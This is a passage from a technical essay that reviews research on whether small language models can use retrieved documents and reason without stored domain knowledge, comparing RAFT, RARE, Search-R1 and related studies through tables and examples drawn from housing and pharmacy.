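Premise 5 is that a small model can apply its reasoning habits to text supplied with a question. A March 2026 experiment suggests that small models can barely find an answer in such text, let alone reason about it.

### The right passage and the wrong answer

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Sanchit Pandey tested four models on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, and half from HotpotQA, where the answer takes several. Each model answered first from memory, to show which questions it could already answer, and then with Wikipedia passages in its context. In one condition, an ordinary search supplied the passages. In the other, Pandey made sure the first passage contained the answer, which was possible for 756 questions.

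| Model | Unknown questions, ordinary search | Unknown questions, answer in passage | Known questions, ordinary search | Known questions, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in its context, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% of the questions it hadn't known, and it lost 42% of those it had. It knew 18.5% of the questions to begin with, so the net effect in percentage points was

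0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 4.2

The same calculation gives a loss of about 3 points with passages from the ordinary search. Telling the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped did not restore the accuracy it had without them. Pandey concludes that retrieval often makes models of this size less accurate, and that better search alone won't help much because the models don't use what the search finds.

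### What the experiment measured

Pandey chose the guaranteed passages by looking for the words of the answer. For a question asking which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, a passage could match by mentioning Denmark without saying anything about Jutland. The collection held 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, so it should rarely include the article that a question is about, yet three quarters of the questions had a matching passage. The best search method, which looked for passages on the question's subject, found the answer's words in its top 20 results for only about a third of the questions.

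Many of the guaranteed passages therefore probably mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, and some may have been correct responses to useless passages. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed little, but the share of useless passages could be much higher than 15%.

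The scoring was also strict. Pandey's program marked one model wrong for answering that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889, because the expected answer was "1889". More lenient scoring raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Strict scoring probably also exaggerates the harm to accuracy on questions the model could already answer. A model counted as knowing an answer only if its first attempt matched the expected wording exactly, so a longer answer to the second prompt could only lower its score.

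Pandey compressed all four models to 4 bits per weight, but this probably matters less, because an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did worse with retrieval. On 200 questions, it scored 17.5% with retrieval and 24.0% without, though it searched the same small collection.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test with better documents and got the opposite result. They used questions from the same two sources as Pandey, two of the same Qwen models without further training, and exact-match scoring. The main difference was that they searched a full 2018 copy of Wikipedia and supplied the top three passages. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 18.3% to 29.9% on HotpotQA. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about as much, rising from 10.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions and from 14.9% to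 25.5% on HotpotQA. Pandey's net losses therefore seem to come mostly from the document collection.

Even smaller models do well when given better evidence. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 926 questions that a 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly by searching, and gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence the larger model had found. The small model answered 74.7% of the questions correctly. The test was favourable because it excluded every question the larger model had failed to answer correctly, but the score still shows that the small model could use supplied text.

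### Practising with the documents open

None of these small models had been trained to answer from documents, and Pandey suggests such training as one remedy. The best-known method is retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT). In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) extend Sanders's exam analogy. They compare retrieval without training to sitting an open-book exam without having studied, and RAFT to practising for that exam.

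Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples that each contained a question, a document with the answer and four documents without it. GPT-4 wrote the target answers by quoting the relevant sentences, reasoning from them and stating a conclusion. The tests included HotpotQA, PubMedQA's questions about medical research, and two tasks that required the right command from a software library's documentation.

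| Llama 2 7B | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Hugging Face commands | TensorFlow commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with documents | 0.0% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Trained and tested without documents | 6.4% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 86.6% |
| Trained without documents, tested with them | 4.4% | 71.6% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| RAFT | 35.3% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% |

On three of the four tests, the model trained without documents did worse when given them. Soudani and colleagues saw a similar decline after training all of a small model's weights on questions and answers. A hospital that fine-tunes its model on questions and answers without documents may therefore make it worse at reading the dose table.

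RAFT avoided this, but part of its advantage over the untrained model came from learning the expected answer style. The untrained model scored almost zero on HotpotQA because it didn't answer in that style. Training on written reasoning also helped. When the researchers trained the model on final answers alone, its accuracy was about 10 points lower on HotpotQA and 15 points lower on the Hugging Face commands.

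Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on the same set of documents they had used in training, so it could memorise some of the content. They encouraged this by leaving the right document out of some training examples, which forces the model to answer from memory. The best share of examples that kept the right document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test. Leaving documents out teaches a bad habit to a model that has to follow changing rules, because it rewards answers that the supplied text doesn't support.

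Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, used much smaller models and kept the governing law in every prompt. They had noticed that small Qwen models kept citing India's criminal procedure code when asked about Bangladeshi law from memory. They fine-tuned three of these models on about 2,000 questions, each with the governing section of the law and many also with four similar sections as distractions. They then tested the models on the 2022 and 2023 Bangladeshi bar exams, in Bangla and in English. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right on all three attempts.

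| Qwen3.5 model | Points gained from retrieved law, before training | After training | Average score, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | −1.0 | +8.1 | 1.8% | 15.9% |
| 2 billion | +0.8 | +7.6 | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| 4 billion | +6.6 | +10.2 | 26.9% | 24.8% |

Pandey's objection holds for very small, untrained models on difficult legal text. The two smallest models got almost no benefit from retrieval until they were trained with the law in their context. The 4-billion-parameter model could already use the law, and training made no statistically detectable difference to its overall accuracy.

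The rule of three correct answers makes some of the changes look larger. When Mahadi and colleagues counted every answer separately, the smallest model gained 7 points instead of 14. Part of the gain also came from answering in the correct form, because the untrained models often failed to state a readable choice or answered Bangla questions in English. The training examples contained only short answers, since examples with written reasoning were too long for the researchers' hardware. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model can learn to read the law, but provides little evidence about whether it can learn to reason from it. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports a similar limit for questions about research papers. Fine-tuning helped small models cope with partly irrelevant documents, but their size still limited how well they reasoned.

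### Taking the facts out of the loss

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, try to train the reasoning itself. Their method, retrieval-augmented reasoning modeling, follows the advice to train habits and supply facts almost to the letter, and has three steps:

1. For each training question, a program searches a document store and puts the results in the prompt.
2. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, reads the question and the documents and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It gets up to eight attempts. For the larger datasets, the researchers keep only traces that reach the right answer.
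3. The small model learns to reproduce the trace and the answer with the same documents in its prompt. The training loss leaves out the prompt, so the model gets no reward for reproducing the documents.

Let *x* be the question and R(*x*) the retrieved documents. Let *k* be the parts of the trace that state facts, and *r* the parts that reason. When the model trains on a trace without documents, the loss is

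loss = −log p(*k* | *x*) − log p(*r* | *x*, *k*)

To make the first term smaller, the model has to produce the facts from the question alone, so training pushes them into the weights. With the documents in the prompt, the loss becomes

loss = −log p(*k* | *x*, R(*x*)) − log p(*r* | *x*, R(*x*), *k*)

The model can find the facts in the documents, so it mainly has to learn how to select them and reason from them.

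Suppose a trace has 20 tokens that state facts and 30 that express reasoning. Without documents, the model gives each fact token a probability of 0.05 and each reasoning token 0.5. With the documents, the probability of each fact token rises to 0.9. For simplicity, assume the probabilities of the reasoning tokens don't change.

| | Loss from facts | Loss from reasoning | Facts' share of the loss |
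|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 20 × −ln 0.05 = 59.9 | 30 × −ln 0.5 = 20.8 | 74% |
| With documents | 20 × −ln 0.9 = 2.1 | 30 × −ln 0.5 = 20.8 | 9% |

The effect on the weights is somewhat smaller than these shares suggest, because a token's effect on the model's output scores during training depends on 1 − p rather than on its loss. By that measure, the facts' share still falls substantially, from 56% to 12%.

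Wang and colleagues tested the idea with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical, legal and financial questions. They treated the most frequent names in the documents as facts and everything else as reasoning. As they supplied more of each document, the loss on the names fell, until the reasoning tokens dominated. They admit that names are only a rough stand-in for facts, which also include things like maximum doses.

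The argument also assumes that the search finds the fact. If the documents lack it, its probability stays near 0.05, and training on the example goes back to teaching the model the fact or, as Dang and colleagues' results suggest, teaching it to guess.

### A training record for the housing authority

The housing authority's real rule is that a tenant must give 14 days' notice. A record that teaches its model to read the rule, whatever the number, could look like this:

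| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the tenant's question from the rules below. Quote the rule you use. | No |
| Misleading passage | Rule 31, parking spaces. A person who rents a parking space must give 7 days' notice, counted from the day after the notice arrives. | No |
| Relevant passage, with a changed fact | Rule 12, flats. A tenant who wants to leave a flat must give 21 days' notice, counted from the day after the notice arrives. | No |
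| Question | My notice to leave my flat reached you on 9 June 2026. When does my tenancy end? | No |
| Reasoning | The tenant rents a flat, so Rule 12 applies. Rule 31 covers only parking spaces. Rule 12 requires "21 days' notice, counted from the day after the notice arrives". Day 1 is 10 June, so day 21 is 30 June. Check: 9 + 21 = 30. | Yes |
| Answer | Your tenancy ends on 30 June 2026 (Rule 12). | Yes |

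Each likely mistake gives a different date. A model that applies the real rule from memory answers 23 June, and one that applies the parking rule answers 16 June. In the next record, the notice period might be 45 days, the relevant rule might come first, and the misleading passage might be an outdated version of Rule 12.

The misleading passage and the quotation come from RAFT, and the treatment of the loss comes from RARE. The changed number adapts the changed-fact test for training. A program can produce thousands of these records from a few templates, have a larger model write the reasoning, and discard any trace that gives the wrong date.

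The authority should also include some records that leave out Rule 12, with an answer explaining that the supplied rules don't settle the question. RAFT would train the model to answer such questions from memory, and RARE's instructions require a definite answer. These records should be a minority, or the model may start refusing to answer even when the rule is supplied.

### How much RARE improved accuracy

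Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the table, "SFT" means fine-tuning and testing without documents. "SFT plus retrieval" means training on traces that QwQ-32B wrote without documents, then testing with documents.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | Retrieval only | SFT plus retrieval | RARE | RARE's lead over SFT plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
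| MedQA (medical exams) | 61.4% | 65.1% | 73.5% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 1.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 52.0% | 54.4% | 72.4% | 69.6% | 75.8% | 6.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 77.1% | 81.2% | 86.7% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 2.1 |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 33.7% | 56.1% | 50.7% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 5.0 |
| CoVERT (tweets about COVID-19) | 51.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% | 41.7% | 66.7% | 25.0 |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 22.9% | 24.0% | 62.1% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 0.2 |
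| FinFact (financial claims) | 34.3% | 56.5% | 53.0% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 7.4 |

The SFT plus retrieval column tests premise 5 most directly, because the model learned to reason without documents and then had to use them. Training without documents raised the model's accuracy with documents from 73.5% to 83.0% on MedQA, and by as much on CaseHOLD. On those two tests, training with documents added almost nothing more. But on PubMedQA and CoVERT, the model trained without documents used them less well than the untrained model did. RARE beat plain retrieval on all seven tests, so its main advantage may be greater reliability.

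RARE's 1.1-point lead on MedQA is hard to interpret because accuracy for SFT plus retrieval varied between 74% and 83%, and Wang and colleagues reported the best figure. RARE's usual lead could therefore be larger, but a comparison whose results vary by 9 points can't measure a difference of about 1 point.

The 25-point lead on CoVERT is even less reliable. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the test, but most of the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions, so 25 points would be 15 questions. SFT plus retrieval also scored 10 points below the untrained model without documents, so that training run probably went wrong. With a Mistral model, the lead was 10 points, or about six questions. RAFT scored 66.7% with Llama, the same as RARE.

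The paper's claim to beat GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 by up to about 20% is also based on CoVERT. With RL after the supervised training, the Llama model scored 81.7%, against 65.7% and 63.3% for the two large models with retrieval. RL without the supervised stage scored 65.0%. On PubHealth, RL did better without the supervised stage, so the benefit of combining the two stages on CoVERT may be due to chance.

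The training data explain part of RARE's advantage. QwQ-32B could read the documents when it wrote RARE's traces, so it answered more questions correctly and produced more usable examples. When Wang and colleagues trained both versions on the same questions, RARE's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 4.0 on FinFact and from 5.0 to 2.3 on PubHealth. These smaller leads, which were statistically significant, are the better estimate of the benefit of having documents in the prompt. RARE also did about as well with 20% of the data as SFT plus retrieval did with 80%.

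RARE beat RAFT by a wide margin on CaseHOLD, where RAFT scored only 33.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RAFT's rigid format and its use of a teacher that doesn't reason at length, so the comparison is partly between teachers. In one of their examples, the RAFT model quoted the retrieved documents accurately but answered wrongly. The question was which of four bodily measures had fallen in a heavy drinker who was vomiting blood. The documents discussed septic shock, in which the blood vessels relax, and the model gave the answer for septic shock, but the patient was in shock from losing blood. The RARE model's output began with the same mistake, then pointed out that the documents described a different kind of shock and corrected the answer. Wang and colleagues chose the example to favour their method, but a pharmacy model could fail in the same way by quoting a real line of the dose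 table that applies to a different patient.

Training a small adapter, with about 1% as many parameters as the model, gave results about as accurate as training all of the weights. The adapter scored 82.3% on MedQA and 73.4% on CaseHOLD, compared with 84.1% and 72.8% for full training. One model trained on all five medical datasets together also did about as well as five separate ones, so the hospital could train one model for several kinds of question.

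The RARE model compares less favourably with large models than the paper's headline suggests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.2% on MedQA without documents, 9 points higher than the RARE model scored with them. Retrieved documents didn't help DeepSeek-R1 on this test, and they lowered QwQ-32B's score from 85.7% to 79.1%. Medical exams require broad medical knowledge, and a few retrieved passages can't replace all of it.

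The RARE model beat DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval by 5 points on PubHealth and 3 on FinFact, but only the RARE model had trained on examples from those datasets. Fine-tuning without documents raised Llama from 33.7% to 56.1% on PubHealth, which suggests that much of the skill lies in learning how that dataset labels claims. A hospital would likewise benefit from a model that had learned its conventions, but the result doesn't mean that the small model reasons better than the large one.

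### Models that search for themselves

In RAFT and RARE, a program searches for documents once, using the question. One search may not be enough when a pharmacist asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen, because the system has to look up the patient's other medicines before it can look up their interactions with ibuprofen.

Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to run their own searches. When the model needs a fact, it writes a query between two markers. The software runs the search, adds the top three passages to the context and lets the model continue. The model can search repeatedly, up to a limit. It receives a reward only if its final answer matches the expected one. It gets no examples of when to search or what to search for, and it learned to search more often during training.

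As in RARE, the training loss excludes the retrieved text, so that RL doesn't adjust the probabilities of passages the model didn't write. Excluding this text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

| Average over seven sets of questions | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 13.4% | 18.1% |
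| Untrained, with one search | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Best version trained with RL, no search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| Best version trained with RL to search | 33.6% | 43.1% |

On these questions, supplying documents to an untrained model worked better than teaching it to reason without documents, and doing both worked best. The larger model gained about twice as much from learning to search as the smaller one did.

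Rewarding only the final answer gives a model as much credit for a correct answer from memory as for one it found in a document. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving extra credit to steps that depend on the retrieved evidence. It identifies those steps by scoring each step again with the evidence hidden, which adds computation to training. The method improved accuracy on seven benchmarks and made the models rely less on memory. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model, tracks the quality of searching and of reasoning separately. A hospital should do the same, since errors in either can lead to a wrong answer.

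Small models also tend to search too little. Liu and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model used a search engine less than a larger model did, even though it needed one more. Training the small model on a 32-billion-parameter model's successful searches helped only a little, because the larger model had often relied on facts that the smaller one hadn't learned. The researchers then kept only the examples in which the larger model looked up everything it needed, dropping those with phrases such as "I remember". The small model's score on HotpotQA rose to 57.6, compared with 47.9 after ordinary distillation and 60.3 for the larger model.

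They also tested whether the trained model could save time by answering from memory when it was confident. When it skipped only the 5% of searches where it was most confident, its score fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the training method. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points. Pandey recommends retrieval only when a model probably lacks the answer, and Karpathy's cognitive core would look up only the facts it lacked. These results suggest that a small model's confidence isn't yet a reliable enough guide to when it can skip a search, so a pharmacy model should look up the dose every time.

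More heavily trained small models can search very well. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (2026) reports that careful selection of training data brought a 7-billion-parameter search model level with GPT-4.1 and above DeepSeek-R1. However, the large models used only ordinary retrieval, because the search procedure didn't consistently help them. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a general 3-billion-parameter model that scored 69.9 on GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks, and matched or beat many larger systems built for such work. As with VibeThinker-3B, a hospital could hardly match this result with its own training.

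### Supplying the plan as text

If facts can go in the context, perhaps reasoning habits can too. *FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the small model's weights unchanged and has a larger model write a plan for each question. The plan breaks the question into conditions and recommends an order for the searches. If one condition is very restrictive, for example, the small model should search for that first and then check the others. If the conditions are independent, it should search for each separately and see which candidates meet them all.

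Yang and colleagues compared this with giving the same models the search tool but no plan. On four sets of difficult questions, plans raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.7% to 41.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved only from 30.7% to about 32%. Both gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best source of plans after seeing the results.

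The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 22.2% when it wrote its own plans and to 26.9% when it used plans from a 32-billion-parameter model. Plans from models with 14 and 72 billion parameters helped slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model can't follow a plan that is too sophisticated for it, but that doesn't explain why plans from the 72-billion-parameter model worked better than those from the 32-billion-parameter model.

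Written plans are easy to inspect and change, so they are worth trying before any training. For routine work, a pharmacist could write one checklist and put it in every prompt. FutureMind's plans differ for each question, so the larger model has to read every question. A hospital that must keep its records in the building would have to run the larger model on its own machines, and a hospital that can do so has much less need for a small one.

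## Whether reasoning works without domain knowledge

Premise 6 is that reasoning habits work without much domain knowledge stored in the weights. It is the most doubtful of the six, because a model may need to know a lot about a field before it can find the facts it lacks.

### Knowing what to look up

Suppose a tenant tells the housing authority that he and his brother rent a flat and that his notice to leave arrived on 1 September 2026, then asks when his tenancy ends. The model finds the notice rule, Rule 12, counts 14 days and answers 15 September. It has quoted the right rule and checked its arithmetic. But Rule 47, in a chapter on joint tenancies, says a notice is valid only if everyone named in the tenancy agreement has signed the notice. The tenant didn't mention signatures or joint tenancies, so the model didn't search for them. An experienced housing officer would have asked whether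 the brother signed.

Cases like this suggest a general objection to premise 6:

1. To look something up, a model must already suspect that it exists and matters.
2. To judge what it finds, it must know what is normal in the field. A pharmacist who sees ten times the usual dose suspects a misprint, but a reader who doesn't know the usual dose copies it out.
3. The model could look up what exists and what is normal, but it would need some knowledge to do those searches too.
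4. So some knowledge of the field has to be in the weights.

Real housing law has the same problem. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) pairs 6,853 questions about American eviction law with the statutes that answer them. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the questions and their statutes scored 0.09 on average, compared with 0.27 for the general questions in Natural Questions. Keyword search therefore performed poorly at finding the right statute among 1.8 million. Results improved when a language model wrote out the legal reasoning that a question might involve and the search used that text as well, but this method relies on legal knowledge in the model's weights.

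Repeated searching can make up for some missing knowledge, because the first result may contain a term, such as "joint tenancy", that the model needs for its next search. In *CIVI* (2026), a test of ten models on civic information, a single search improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point over answering from memory. Letting the models run their own searches improved it by 10 points. Small models may benefit less, because they tend to stop early. After ordinary distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues studied averaged 1.89 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for its 32-billion-parameter teacher.

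### Reasoning tied to its examples

Goedecke's deeper objection to the cognitive core also applies to premise 6. People learn a technique from concrete examples, and can generalize it only after applying it many times. If a model's reasoning depends on its examples in the same way, removing the facts would remove the technique too. Goedecke adds that large models seem to have broader abstractions. For example, a small model may have an internal pattern for dogs, while a large one also has patterns for animals and pets. Good reasoning may need these broader abstractions, and a small model may not have room for them.

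The evidence on whether knowledge and reasoning are separate inside a model is mixed. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that a model which had learned a fact for one task often could not use it in another, and that different weights were involved. Reasoning traces helped, partly by engaging weights tied to other tasks. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing models' internal states with and without a reasoning trace. It places knowledge in the early layers, where the states were similar, and reasoning in the later layers, where they differed. This evidence is weaker because it shows where the processing changes, not what the weights there store.

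VibeThinker-3B's mathematics scores are good evidence that reasoning doesn't require a large model. But its developers trained it on a great many mathematical problems, so the scores do little to show that a model can reason in a domain without examples from it, and a pharmacy model would need pharmacy examples.

Research on doctors also suggests that expert reasoning depends on stored knowledge. Doctors handle routine cases largely by recognising familiar patterns of symptoms, according to the summary in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One theory is that they remember an "illness script" for each disease, an account of how it usually appears, and turn to slower analysis when a case doesn't fit.

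One of the paper's examples of a question that needs reasoning also depends on recognising a pattern of symptoms. A mechanic repairing a neighbour's tractor becomes short of breath. He is sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are contracted. Together these symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning, but the question never mentions poison. A model that missed the pattern might look up asthma and correctly apply guidance for the wrong condition.

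### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured how much reasoning adds to recall. They gave 15 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered once immediately, with a single letter, and once after writing out its reasoning. They treated the immediate score as a measure of recalled knowledge and the difference between the two scores as the contribution of reasoning:

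reasoning gain = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

| Model | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 53.9% | 50.0% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 53.5% | 50.9% | 10.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 60.9% | 63.0% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 67.8% | 71.8% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
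| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

Only the three smallest models failed to gain from reasoning. The smallest Llama model changed 53% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7% for the largest. Some of this is probably guessing, because a model that scores 35% on questions with four options has guessed many of its right answers and will lose most of those when it guesses again. Guessing explains less of the result for the Qwen and Gemma models, which started at about 54%.

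The effect of reasoning also varied greatly by subject. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Subject | Average of 15 models | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 32 billion | QwQ, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +22.3 | +27.6 | +13.9 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +7.2 | +12.1 | +8.8 | +16.9 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +5.6 | +10.6 | +6.6 | +12.6 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | −6.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +4.6 |
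| Law | −0.9 | −6.9 | +0.2 | −2.3 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −9.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −12.4 | −1.9 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

These figures are discouraging for both the hospital and the housing authority, since reasoning barely helped in medicine and slightly hurt in law. Yang and colleagues explain that reasoning can't fill a gap in knowledge and gives the model more chances to introduce errors. But most of these models were only prompted to think at length. QwQ, which was trained to reason, gained 10.5 points in law, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size lost 2.3. Better reasoning can evidently help in law, at least in a model of that size.

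Reasoning can also help a model recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that reasoning made every model they tested more likely to answer a factual question correctly at least once in several attempts. The less capable models gained most, although the paper's example of such a model has 32 billion parameters.

### What limits accuracy in medicine

Medical exams are a harder test of premise 6 than mathematics, because they require both knowledge and reasoning. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, fine-tuned Qwen models on medical questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then varied how long the models could reason. These are average scores across ten sets of questions:

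| Model | Before, with a step-by-step prompt | After 1,000 examples | After 23,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 53.4% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 61.0% | 68.2% | not tested |

Training on a thousand examples helped both models, which gives some support to the idea that reasoning habits can be taught with little data outside mathematics. But even before this training, the larger model scored slightly above the smaller one's best result. Longer reasoning helped only up to about 4,000 tokens. Forcing a model to continue by adding "Wait" made little difference overall and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one case, the model correctly named the artery that stops fused kidneys from rising to their normal position, but when forced to reconsider, it recalled a false fact and changed its answer.

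In another case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples reasoned for longer than the other two and still failed, because it lacked the knowledge of which larger artery supplies the anterior ethmoidal artery. The other two had it and needed only a short reasoning trace. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main limit was missing knowledge, which longer reasoning can't supply.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. GPT-4o divided each medical reasoning trace into steps and checked the facts in them against textbooks. The knowledge index is the share of steps that agreed with the textbooks. Information gain is how much the average step reduced another model's uncertainty about the right answer. The paper compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code.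 Both models received the same medical training before the comparison.

| Starting model and medical training | Accuracy | Knowledge index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, SFT | 52.8% | 63.4 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary, SFT then RL | 60.0% | 64.2 | 2.35 |
| Distilled, SFT | 38.1% | 56.5 | 2.25 |
| Distilled, SFT then RL | 31.5% | 54.3 | 2.31 |

The model distilled to reason about mathematics scored 15 to 29 points lower than the one without that training. This is a strong reason not to train a pharmacy model on mathematical reasoning and expect the habits to carry over. But it doesn't show that the habits failed to carry over, because the distilled model also made more factual errors, and its earlier training may have made it lose medical knowledge.

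The knowledge index correlated with accuracy more closely than information gain did on four of the five tests. Across all five, its correlation with accuracy was 0.998, about 0.3 higher than information gain's. But these results come from only a handful of closely related models, too few to trust a near-perfect correlation. RL also improved the ordinary model's knowledge index, although RL teaches few new facts. The researchers think it taught the model to avoid lines of reasoning that contained factual errors, so knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate even in this study.

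Thapa and colleagues argue that reasoning is the more serious limit. They trained a classifier to sort questions from 11 medical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% depended heavily on reasoning. If most exam questions test recall, knowledge will predict exam scores. Models also did worse on the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, scored 44.8% on those and 56.9% on the knowledge questions. They add that a system can look up facts but can't use a reference work to weigh competing diagnoses. However, the reasoning questions were also much longer, and some of them, as in the tractor case, depend on recognising something the question doesn't name.

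The m1 models also had to answer from memory, so their failures show that they lacked knowledge, but not that the knowledge had to be in the weights. RARE's results on medical exams suggest that text in the context can supply much of the missing knowledge if the search finds it.

### Failures that more thinking cannot fix

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues tested whether a stuck model needs more thought or more information. They interrupted eight models partway through failed attempts at mathematics and science problems and had each continue eight times from the same point. They classed a failure as one of execution if at least one continuation succeeded, and as one of knowledge if none did.

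When a model failed because it lacked knowledge, adding a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" helped only modestly, and a hint from an unrelated problem did almost nothing. A relevant hint that didn't give away the answer helped much more. These failures were more common in science than in mathematics. The small models expressed doubt often enough, but their doubts led to less improvement.

Small models have less knowledge than larger ones, and they also gained less from the same hints. The hints were easier to use than search results would be, because a much larger model wrote each one for the problem at hand and had already selected the relevant information.

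Lee and colleagues then trained FlyBy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to work on a problem first and then query a stronger model for what was missing. The stronger model received only FlyBy's query, not the problem. The table gives the share of hard problems each system solved at least once in eight attempts.

| System | Six benchmarks | Expert medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion, alone | 21.2% | 15.7% |
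| The same model trained to search documents | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| The same model, asking one question before it starts | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| FlyBy, 4 billion | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, alone | 41.6% | 32.8% |

Searching documents didn't help at all on the expert medical questions. Querying after some reasoning worked better than querying at the start, and the advantage grew on harder problems, which suggests that working on a problem helps reveal what information a model lacks. The comparison isn't clean, because FlyBy could make several queries and use stronger models. It may also have received some of their reasoning along with their facts. Like FutureMind, it also depends on a larger model.

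### Putting the missing knowledge somewhere else

The objection shows that knowledge of what matters must be somewhere in the system, but it doesn't have to be in the small model. If the housing authority's staff add a note under Rule 12 referring joint tenants to Rule 47, the model needs much less knowledge.

*Big Reasoning with Small Models* does something similar on a large scale, retrieving procedures as well as facts. Its researchers grouped the training questions from three exams by similarity, and GPT-5 wrote an instruction for each group containing background knowledge and a list of steps. For each test question, a program gave the small models the five closest instructions. The models had no further training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

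| Size of model | Medical exams | Law exams | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion (four models) | +2.5 | −3.3 | +1.5 |
| 3 to 4 billion (three models) | +6.3 | +7.0 | +2.0 |
| 7 to 9 billion (four models) | +12.5 | +8.3 | +6.8 |
| 14 billion (two models) | +7.5 | +9.5 | +7.0 |

The models with at least 3 billion parameters nearly always improved, while results for the smaller ones varied widely. On the medical exam, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11 points and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 15. Short instructions worked better than long ones. Giving the models only the background or only the steps still helped, but less than giving them both. The background alone raised scores by about 2 points more than the steps alone, so even a method built around procedures relied heavily on facts.

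The gains would probably be smaller in a hospital. GPT-5 wrote most of the medical instructions from a single exam question each, and the test questions came from the same exam. Using broader groups of questions barely changed average accuracy, which partly reduces this concern. Some models also started at about the level of guessing. The two models that gained the most in law had scored 22% and 26% without help on four-option questions, so the instructions may have mainly helped them give a readable answer.

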